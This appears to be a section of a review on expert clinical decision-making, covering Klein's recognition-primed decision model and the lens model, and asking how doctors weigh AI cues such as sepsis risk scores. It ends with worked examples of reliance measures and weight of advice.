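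They identified 156 decision points, moments at which the commander could have acted differently. The commanders decided in under a minute at 78% of these points. At 127 points (81%), they recognised the situation as familiar and knew what to do. They compared options at 18 (just under 12%). At the remaining 11, the situation was unfamiliar and they had to construct a new course of action.

Commanders seldom matched a fire to a particular past fire. The researchers found only three cases, and each concerned a detail. One commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and ordered the crowd back. In general, the commanders had seen so many fires that their memories of them had merged into a prototype, a pattern of how such fires look and develop.

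When commanders did compare options, they usually based their choice on a single consideration. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and used a ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because it was safer.

Commanders compared options much more often, at 8 of 22 decision points, when a storage tank at an oil pumping station ruptured in midwinter and caught fire. Companies from six small towns attended, and nobody there had fought anything like it. The fire burned for a week, and the crews contained it largely because they brought in consultants who had seen such fires before and knew at once what to do. Without this fire, the share of recognition rises to 117 of 134 decision points, or 87%. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's current company, ShadowBox Training, quotes the higher count.

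Klein wrote in 2008 that the proportion of recognition-primed decisions generally ranged from 80% to 90%. A table in the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues lists results from several studies, and only the first reaches that range.

| People studied | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study: experts | 48 | 58% |
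| City fire commanders, second study: novices | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Much of the drop comes from what the researchers counted. In the first study they counted every decision point in an incident, even trivial ones, but in the second only non-routine command decisions. In these studies they also classed a decision as analytical if the person compared options at all, even briefly.

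The book concludes that recognition is the most frequent strategy even for difficult decisions. The table supports this for the experienced groups, though sometimes narrowly, but not for beginners. The model predicts this difference, but the groups are small and did different jobs. Somewhat more than half is a better estimate than over 80% for the share of hard decisions that experts make by recognition.

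### The critical decision interview

All these percentages depend on how researchers got people to describe their thinking. Klein's team adapted the critical incident technique, an older method of asking workers about unusual events. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, call the result the critical decision method. An interview takes about two hours and goes through the same incident several times:

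1. The expert chooses a difficult incident and tells the whole story without interruption.
2. The interviewer draws up a timeline and asks what the expert could see, hear and know at each moment.
3. At each decision point, the interviewer asks about the goal, the information available, any other options and the basis for the choice.

Researchers can use the interview answers to list the cues that mattered and trace how the expert's view of the situation changed. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management*, for instance, uses such interviews to compare how heart specialists and emergency physicians interpret data about children with congenital heart disease.

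The fireground study's reliance on memory is an obvious weakness. About a third of the incidents had happened within the previous three months, but four were more than five years old. People who know how an incident ended may remember their decision as more obvious than it was and forget an alternative they considered only briefly. Such errors would inflate the share of decisions attributed to recognition.

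The researchers never simply asked why an officer had acted, because psychologists had shown that people often answer such questions with plausible guesses. They also pressed for signs that the officers had compared options, but the officers firmly denied doing so. The researchers had expected to find comparisons, so they are unlikely to have talked the officers out of reporting them.

More recent researchers have tried to rely less on memory. *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2025) combined video of emergency departments with stimulated recall, in which people typically comment on recordings of their own work. Watching a recording can remind a physician what happened, but it cannot reveal thinking that was unconscious at the time.

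The coding of decision points is a more serious weakness. The officers rarely felt that they had chosen between alternatives, so the researchers had to work out what the alternatives were. If an officer could not name one, the researchers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. They called this part of the analysis "largely inferential". This coding also raised the share of decisions attributed to recognition, because a decision point counted as a decision made without comparison even when only the interviewer had thought of an alternative.

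Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way, and their totals vary slightly (the text gives 16 comparisons and the table 18). They say they do not offer the data as firm evidence for the model. In later work, coders agreed on 87% to 94% of classifications, but this agreement shows only that they applied the same rules.

Michael Doherty, a laboratory psychologist who contributed a critical chapter to the 1993 book, raised a deeper objection, that a commander who reports thinking of only one way to fight a fire may still have weighed others unconsciously. Klein replied in another chapter that nobody can prove that something did not happen, so those who believe in hidden comparisons should provide the evidence. He added that the commanders hardly had time for a formal analysis in under a minute.

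Neither argument settles whether commanders compared options unconsciously. A fast unconscious comparison need not resemble a formal analysis, and interviews could not detect it. The interviews do support the narrower claim that commanders seldom compared options consciously, which is what matters when designing a screen on which experts are supposed to compare options.

The model also predicts that the first option an expert thinks of should usually be a good one, which researchers can test without asking people to remember anything. Klein reports an experiment in which the first moves that occurred to chess players were much better than chance. This shows that experience can produce good first options, but not whether players weigh alternatives before they become aware of a move.

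In the fireground study, commanders had more than one option in mind at only 28 decision points, and they compared options at 16 of these. So they rarely thought of a second option, though they were quite willing to compare when they did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that showing a doctor another treatment could change how the doctor decides, even if the display gives no reason to prefer that treatment.

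### Nurses who noticed infection early

The best-known medical use of the critical decision method concerns nurses who care for premature babies. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests confirmed it (24 to 48 hours before, according to the 1993 book), but at first they could not explain how they knew.

Kahneman and Klein describe how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses about specific babies and identified a range of cues and patterns that were early signs of sepsis. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and used them to create a training programme.

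The study makes a strong case that experts can use cues they cannot readily name. But interviews about past cases cannot show how accurate the nurses were. To measure accuracy, researchers would also need to know how often nurses suspected an infection in babies who turned out to be well.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, partly addressed this problem by asking for mistakes as well as successes. Nineteen nurses from three hospitals described babies at risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of those who develop it. Each nurse described a suspicion that proved correct, then was asked for one that proved wrong and for a case in which they had missed the early signs.

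A swollen belly or blood in the stool can have harmless causes, and nearly every baby on the ward shows a sign like these during its stay. When one or two appeared, experienced nurses became mildly suspicious and looked for signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity. If those appeared as well, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. If the belly became hard or discoloured, they sought help immediately. In RPD terms, the nurses' tentative recognition produced expectancies, which they checked over the following hours.

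Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five newer ones, a result that fits the model less well. All the newer nurses had at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn the pattern, and five people are too few to reveal a modest difference. Still, the study cannot show that long experience produced the skill.

### Stories in the emergency department

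Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo (2025), in *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, observe that researchers have rarely studied clinicians in the field. In a recent exception, researchers at Klein's company, Johns Hopkins and the University of South Florida interviewed 43 practitioners from three emergency departments about difficult diagnoses. According to ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* (2026), practitioners often had a working diagnosis within moments of seeing the patient. They used a story to connect the symptoms to a possible diagnosis in 63.3% of cases, and listed the possible diagnoses and ruled them in or out in 30%.

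This evidence seems to fall short of the strong support for the RPD model that ShadowBox Training claims. People asked to recount a memorable case are likely to tell a story, whether or not they thought in stories at the time. The team also set out to study how clinicians reach successful diagnoses, so the interviews cannot show whether stories lead to more correct diagnoses than lists do. In addition, a method that clinicians used in three out of ten cases is not rare.

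The practitioners knew that a first story can mislead, and they worried about fixation, or locking onto one finding or diagnosis too early. A relative who insists that "it's always a UTI" (urinary tract infection) may lead staff to miss a heart problem. Many practitioners therefore preferred to interpret the evidence before hearing anyone else's opinion. One never wanted to be told that an electrocardiogram was normal, and always looked at it fresh. Someone with this habit might well object to a display that marks a finding as unusual before the doctor has read the chart.

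### How data and frames shape each other

In the simplest form of the RPD model, the expert either recognises the situation or does not, but difficult diagnoses tend to develop more gradually. Klein and several colleagues later proposed the data/frame account to describe this gradual process, which they call sensemaking. A frame is a structure that connects and explains facts, such as a story or a map. An illness script can serve as a frame.

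In this account, a few striking facts bring a frame to mind, which then influences which further facts the person looks for and how they interpret them. The person uses new facts that fit to fill in the frame, but may begin to question it if some do not fit. The person can then keep the frame by explaining those facts away, compare it with another frame, or replace it.

In one incident from the fireground study, an officer questioned his frame without having another to replace it. He led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the main fire at the back, and sprayed it with water. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was actually in the basement, and within a minute the floor collapsed.

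The officer attributed his decision to a sixth sense. The researchers explain it as a response to a mismatch, because the heat, noise and effect of water did not fit together as they normally do in a house fire. He could act on the mismatch without working out its cause.

The same fact can support one frame and challenge another. If Richard's doctor already thinks he has too much fluid, his rising oxygen requirement fits that view. A doctor who thinks Richard is recovering will find it harder to explain and may look for a new lung infection. An AI display that flags the oxygen requirement could therefore make the first doctor more confident and the second less confident.

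Fixation, in these terms, means keeping a frame for too long. The account describes this well but does not predict when it will happen, because it is consistent with people either explaining away an awkward fact or changing their minds.

### RPD and dual-process theory

Klein describes the model as a blend of intuitive pattern matching and deliberate, analytical mental simulation, whereas Croskerry treats these decisions as mainly intuitive. Klein argues that intuition alone would be too risky, because it sometimes suggests flawed options, and that analysis alone would be too slow.

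Klein's description fits the definitions of Evans and Stanovich fairly well. Recognition is Type 1 processing. Imagining a woman in a harness she is not yet wearing is Type 2 because it is hypothetical thinking, even though the commander on the overpass did it several times in under a minute. But nobody gave the fire commanders a memory task while they worked to test whether this imagining used working memory, so the evidence for calling it Type 2 is what they said they imagined.

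RPD is therefore compatible with dual-process theory. The expert thinks of an action through Type 1 recognition and may then test it through Type 2 simulation. A simple match involves little or no simulation. If the expert finds a problem during simulation, they go back to recognition for another action. This is close to the default-interventionist version of dual-process theory. RPD does contradict the older theory that people choose by rating several options against each other.

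In dual-process research on bias, reflection often means applying a rule of logic or probability that intuition has ignored, whereas in RPD the expert tests an action by mentally simulating it, using the same experience that brought it to mind. A doctor who has never seen diuretics cause a collapse in blood pressure may both think of them too readily and fail to imagine the danger. Simulation is therefore a weaker safeguard than the word "analytical" suggests, and how far to trust either recognition or simulation depends on what the person has had the chance to learn.

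There is also some doubt about how often intensive care doctors decide this way. In the 1993 book, Klein reports that recognition is more likely when people are experienced, short of time and in unstable conditions. Analysis is more common when the data are abstract numbers, when different groups disagree, or when people must justify their choice. A doctor at Richard's bedside may be short of time, but also has 56 indicators to read and colleagues who may want reasons. The doctor seems more likely to combine recognition and comparison than to use either alone.

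Based on the model, Klein and colleagues suggested in 1988 that experts under time pressure would ignore decision aids that supply options, or perform worse with them, and that aids that help people understand the situation would improve performance. They had not tested either idea. If they were right, a flag on Richard's oxygen requirement could help his doctor more than a recommended plan, because the flag would arrive while the doctor was still working out what kind of case this was.

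## When an expert can learn to trust a cue

Recognition helps experts only if the cues that trigger it actually indicate the situation they think they are in. Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition and spent several years working out when people can trust it. The conditions they agreed on in 2009 concern cues such as a baby's colour or the heat of a fire, but apply equally to a risk score on a screen.

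### Valid cues and good feedback

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue reminds the expert of something they have learned and that memory supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment must offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

Stock traders lack valid cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead, in environments the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked". Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

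Kahneman and Klein rate medicine as a fairly high-validity environment, but they expect any professional to be skilled at some tasks and not at others. In a review of many occupations, physicians and nurses appeared in both the group with real expertise and the group without it.

Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether a task has cues they can learn to trust. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, regardless of its quality, so people tend to be too sure when their evidence is both redundant and flimsy. Dawson, Connors and colleagues (1993), in *Hemodynamic Assessment in Managing the Critically Ill*, found no relation between confidence and accuracy in a task close to Richard Sullivan's case. They asked 198 physicians to estimate three measures of circulation in 846 patients, just before a catheter in the heart measured the actual values. Experienced physicians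 were significantly more confident than their juniors but no more accurate.

### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

Kahneman's tradition, the study of heuristics and biases, has its roots in a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every case. In a later review of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, the formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

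Kahneman and Klein agree that these results do not show clinicians missing strong, obvious cues. Formulas outperform people mainly where cues are weak, because they detect faint regularities and apply them the same way every time. They also do better in highly predictable settings, where people fail because their attention lapses.

Kahneman and Klein accept that each of their fields overlooks something. Researchers who study biases tend to find errors more interesting than skill, while naturalistic researchers dislike the whole idea of bias, although experts do make predictable errors. Even after agreeing on this, Kahneman was still fascinated by persistent errors and Klein still recoiled at talk of bias. The fields also judge experts by different standards. Klein's compares them with their best colleagues, while Kahneman's compares them with the best possible use of the information, so a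 clinician can be better than any novice and still be less accurate than a formula.

Kahneman and Klein still disagree about how often professionals have confident intuitions without the skill to justify them. When an organisation struggles to introduce a formal decision aid, Kahneman usually sees the difficulty as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the aid. Klein's side stresses that a good algorithm needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. Several of these requirements are hard for sepsis software to meet.

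### Cue validity and cue weight

A doctor can give a cue too much or too little influence, however valid it is. The lens model describes how people use cues to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as a patient's intelligence. It distinguishes cue validity, which is how well a cue predicts the truth, from cue weight, which is how strongly the cue moves the person's judgment. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model to study perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955.

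*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Hammond in which ten clinical psychologists judged the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated each feature with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test to find its validity, and with the psychologists' judgments to find how much weight they gave it. The median correlation between judged and measured IQ was 0.47.

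The lens model equation divides accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Achievement | Correlation between the person's judgments and the truth |
| Rₑ | Predictability | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth |
| Rₛ | Consistency | How closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the person's own judgments |
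| G | Matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums, which is high when the person weights the cues as the environment does |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, for instance because the person uses a valid cue that the researcher left out |

For a hypothetical doctor with Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.9, G = 0.7 and C = 0.1, the first part of the equation is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. The second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.436 = 0.026, so achievement is 0.53. Perfect consistency (Rₛ = 1) would raise achievement only to 0.56, but perfect matching (G = 1) would raise it to 0.75, so this doctor mainly needs to learn better weights. If C is zero, achievement cannot exceed predictability (Rₑ), however skilled the doctor is.

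Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged results from 259 judgment tasks. Mean achievement was 0.55, matching was 0.81, consistency was 0.80 and predictability was 0.79. Experts were no better than novices at matching after the researchers adjusted for task differences.

In intensive care, Speroff, Connors and Dawson (1989), in *Lens Model Analysis of Hemodynamic status in the critically Ill*, found a wide gap between how well cues predicted patients' condition and how much weight physicians gave them. Physicians estimated the circulatory state of 440 patients before catheter measurements. Their estimates correlated 0.42 with the measured values, while the clinical information available to them correlated 0.67. Later tests contributed 30% to the explanation of the patients' actual state, but only 7% of the physicians' judgment was related to those tests.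 Most of the physicians were junior, with 105 house staff among the 123, according to Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*.

### Can doctors learn what an AI cue is worth?

Like other cues, AI cues vary in validity, and a doctor has to learn how much weight to give each one. The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score built into a widely used hospital record system, shows how hard this can be.

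*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports how version 2 of the model performed in four US health systems. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For patients the model correctly identified, lead time is how long its prediction came before clinicians recognised sepsis.

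| Health system | AUROC | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 7.1 hours |
| OHSU (Oregon) | 0.85 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 3.2 hours |

A doctor who moved from MetroHealth to Michigan would find that the score was worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, but often gave more warning. Differences between the hospitals' patients may explain some of this variation. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients.

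These figures also overstate how well the score works for a doctor on the ward. Researchers commonly use each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but a doctor sees one reading at a time and cannot know whether it will be the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated performance both ways for version 2 in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per reading. Only 4% of positive readings were correct, or about 24 false alarms for each true one.

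Feedback is a bigger problem than validity. Suppose the score rises, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers. The antibiotics may have stopped an infection, or the patient may never have had sepsis, and the doctor usually cannot tell which. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly note that emergency physicians see the immediate result of a treatment but not its long-term consequences. Even if a physician later learns how the patient did, other people's treatment has affected the outcome by then.

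A model's onset time for sepsis may also differ from a doctor's. Many models are trained to predict the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a standard definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert could therefore come before the Sepsis-3 onset and still be too late to be useful to the doctor.

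Software updates can undo what a doctor has learned about a model's scores. In the first version of the Epic model, the company recommended an alert at a score of 6. If a new version distributes patients differently across the scale, a 6 no longer means what it did. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite earlier research showing that an update can make the human and AI together perform worse even when it improves the AI's predictions.

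So doctors are unlikely to develop skilled intuition about a sepsis score just by using it, but they might learn its value if someone told them how well it predicts sepsis. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome, and found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgment helped. A hospital could tell its doctors how often patients with a given score had sepsis there, and recalculate the figure after every update to the score. The doctors would then know the score's validity, much as they know the accuracy of a blood test, without having to learn it from experience.

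### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a doctor who knows exactly how valid an AI cue is can give it too much weight, because the program may have computed it from findings the doctor has already considered.

An invented example shows the size of the error. A doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a new infection, then notices a high white cell count. Suppose this finding is three times as common in patients with such an infection as in similar patients without one, a likelihood ratio of 3. To update the probability, the doctor converts it to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

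| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the finding | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| After wrongly counting it again | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 69% |

Now the AI flags the same white cell count. If the program flags every count this high, the flag would appear whether or not the patient had an infection, so its own likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 43%. A doctor who treats the flag as a second piece of evidence reaches 69%. If the white cell count has also raised a risk score, a doctor who counts that too reaches 87%.

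An AI cue sometimes reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested an earlier version of the Epic model on patients at the University of Michigan. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the model's accuracy was 62% with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, where guessing would score 50%. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data the model used "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". A doctor who orders a culture and then sees the score rise may therefore mistake their own suspicion for independent confirmation. Epic replied that other organisations had reported benefits from the same model.

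Version 2 seems less open to this criticism. In the four health systems, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when researchers compared it with signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The result may depend on which sign researchers use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, under Sepsis-3, leaving out predictions made after orders for cultures and antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. Leaving out predictions made after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to look for poor blood flow, lowered it to 0.75.

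The best evidence that clinicians double-count comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and also double-counted, treating it as independent of their own reading although both drew on the same image.

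Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving AI information too little weight cannot by itself make it harmful, but ignoring its overlap with the radiologist's own information can. In their experiment, when the AI was uncertain, radiologists did worse with its estimates than without them. But the researchers inferred the double-counting from a statistical model of the radiologists' answers, and other habits of thought might produce a similar pattern.

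Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calculate how much harm to expect. They define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the person and the AI are equally capable and half the cues overlap, the ideal weight is two-thirds for each one's evidence. With complete overlap, it is one-half for each, which counts everything once. Someone who ignores the overlap gives both full weight.

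In their model, counting the same cues twice can do little harm to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 84% of the time, and the AI has half of the doctor's cues and no others. A doctor who adds the AI's evidence at full weight is right 83% of the time, by their formula. If the AI has all the doctor's cues, accuracy is again 84%, because counting everything twice makes the doctor more certain without changing which answer looks more likely.

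This result assumes that both answers were equally likely at the start and that the doctor acts on whichever ends up above 50%. The patient with the high white cell count began at 20%. A doctor who gives antibiotics above 50% would hold off at 43% and treat at 69%, so double-counting would change the decision.

### When an AI cue adds information

Amin and colleagues define the value of AI information to a person as how much it could improve on the best that person could do without it. A very accurate score may have little value if it only duplicates what the doctor already knows, and a less accurate score that adds new information may have more.

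A doctor can learn a good deal from the outcomes of similar patients. Richard's chart does not record what happened to the 100 patients whom Sivaraman and colleagues' program would match to him, and no doctor remembers that many comparable cases without distortion. But those outcomes only show how patients like Richard fare, and the program chose those patients using his chart. A doctor who puts Richard's risk of death at 40% after reading the chart, and then sees a score of 40%, should stay near 40%. A score of 25% is a reason to reconsider the estimate.

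Small numbers limit what the doctor can learn from such outcomes. If 30 of the 100 similar patients died, a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 21% to 40%. The program gives an estimate for a particular plan if at least 10 of those patients received it. If three of 10 died, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Patients who received different plans may also have differed in how sick they were, so a lower death rate does not prove that a plan is better.

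An AI cue can be useful even when it contains no new facts. The physicians Speroff and colleagues studied got much less out of the clinical information than they could have, and a program that weighted the same facts better could correct their estimates. Doctors would have to use the program's estimate to replace or adjust their own, because treating it as additional evidence would count the same facts twice.

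A flag can also alert the doctor to something they have missed. Kong and colleagues define overlap by the cues the person has, so a number in the chart that the doctor hasn't read still counts as new information. If the doctor in the invented example had overlooked the white cell count, the flag should move their estimate from 20% to 43%.

Doctors who rarely miss such findings have less to gain, and lists of findings may even hinder them. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Some first read a list of every feature visible in the photograph, including those that didn't matter for the diagnosis. The list made residents more accurate, but family doctors and dermatologists less accurate than when they examined the photograph in their usual way.

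## Reliance on AI advice and how it is measured

When an AI cue is a recommendation, researchers usually study its influence as reliance, which is how far a person's final decision follows the advice. Experiments have clearly shown that wrong advice leads clinicians to make errors. But the usual measures of reliance require a known right answer, and sepsis treatment seldom has one.

### A first judgment, then advice, then a decision

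Most research on AI-assisted decisions uses an accept-or-reject sequence from the judge-advisor model, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. In this model, a "judge" forms a view, an "advisor" offers another, and the judge makes the final decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of studies around 2020 in which AI researchers adopted the model, with the AI as the advisor.

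In a typical experiment, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and may then revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this order. Without the first answer, researchers cannot distinguish people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. But a doctor on a ward may see the AI display before forming any view, which leaves no first judgment to compare. Participants were novices at the task in 20 of the 22 experiments.

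### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Older research on automation called them misuse and disuse. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A doctor who accepts all the advice of a very accurate program will usually be right, but is not relying on it appropriately, because the doctor would also accept its errors.

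Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A doctor who distrusts a program may still follow it for lack of time.

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, define it as the tendency to disregard or not search for contradictory information after accepting an AI's solution as correct. According to Sánchez, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, also warns of automation complacency, which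 is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that is usually right.

Over-reliance can occur without automation bias. For example, a doctor may search carefully for contrary evidence, find none and accept advice that turns out to be wrong.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Long experience gave only partial protection against the wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced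 radiologists. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy, so these gaps probably overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered it compared with unaided reading.

### Agreement, switching and discrimination

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the same behaviour can look quite different depending on the measure. Suppose a doctor must decide whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia or heart failure. The AI agrees with the doctor's first answer for 80 patients and disagrees for 20. Among those 20, the AI is right in 12 cases and the doctor in the other eight. The doctor switches to the AI's answer in eight of the 20 cases, correctly in six and wrongly in two. The table scores these decisions on four measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines.

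| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all first disagreements | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the AI's answer, out of the cases where only the AI was right | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Answers the doctor kept, out of the cases where only the doctor was right | 6 of 8 (75%) |

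The doctor had already given 80 of the 88 matching answers before seeing the AI's, so the agreement fraction of 88% doesn't show heavy reliance. The last two measures are more informative because they show that the doctor missed half the chances to correct an error and resisted most of the bad advice.

Definitions of over-reliance differ too. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older definition, which counts a final answer as over-reliance whenever it matches a wrong answer from the AI, even if the participant already held that answer. Another ten included only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. Identical behaviour in two experiments can therefore produce different rates of over-reliance.

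Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. They distinguish between the harm of following the AI too often or too seldom and the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the patients' records contain enough information to settle who is right each time. A perfect judge would follow the AI in 12 of the 20 disagreements and get all 20 right. Someone who followed it only eight times, but always when it was right, would get 16 right. The doctor gets 12 right. So four of the doctor's eight errors come from following the AI too rarely, and the other four from failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is might reduce the first kind of error, but it would not show which recommendations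 to reject.

This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the research. People with AI support often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet Guo and colleagues note that most errors in several such experiments came from accepting wrong advice. Both can be true if people follow the AI too seldom overall and also choose poorly when to follow it.

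### Weight of advice

Accepting or rejecting is too crude a description when the decision is a dose. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the final judgment covers:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 500 ml of fluid an hour, the AI advises 250 and the doctor settles on 400. The weight of advice is (400 − 500) / (250 − 500) = −100 / −250 = 0.4. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

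Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people, covering many kinds of estimate. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. In all three cases, people on average stayed closer to their own estimate, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions two possible causes: people adjust too little from their first number, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's.

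Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 on advice as rational, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. This standard is hard to apply in a hospital, because a program that uses the same chart as the doctor does not give an independent estimate, and either of them may be much more accurate than the other. A weight of 0.4 may therefore be too low, too high or about right.

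The formula also gives odd results, or none, in some ordinary situations.

| First judgment (ml/h) | Advice (ml/h) | Final judgment (ml/h) | Weight of advice | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 400 | 0.4 | Moved part of the way |
| 500 | 250 | 550 | −0.2 | Moved away from the advice |
| 500 | 250 | 200 | 1.2 | Went past the advice |
| 500 | 490 | 450 | 5 | Went past advice that was close to the first judgment |
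| 250 | 250 | 250 | Undefined | Received matching advice |

When the advice matches the first judgment, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to drop the case. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, this removed 2.33% of answers. The share could be much larger on a ward, where an accurate program should often agree with a competent doctor. Matching advice can still change what a doctor does, for instance by reassuring one who would otherwise have called a colleague.

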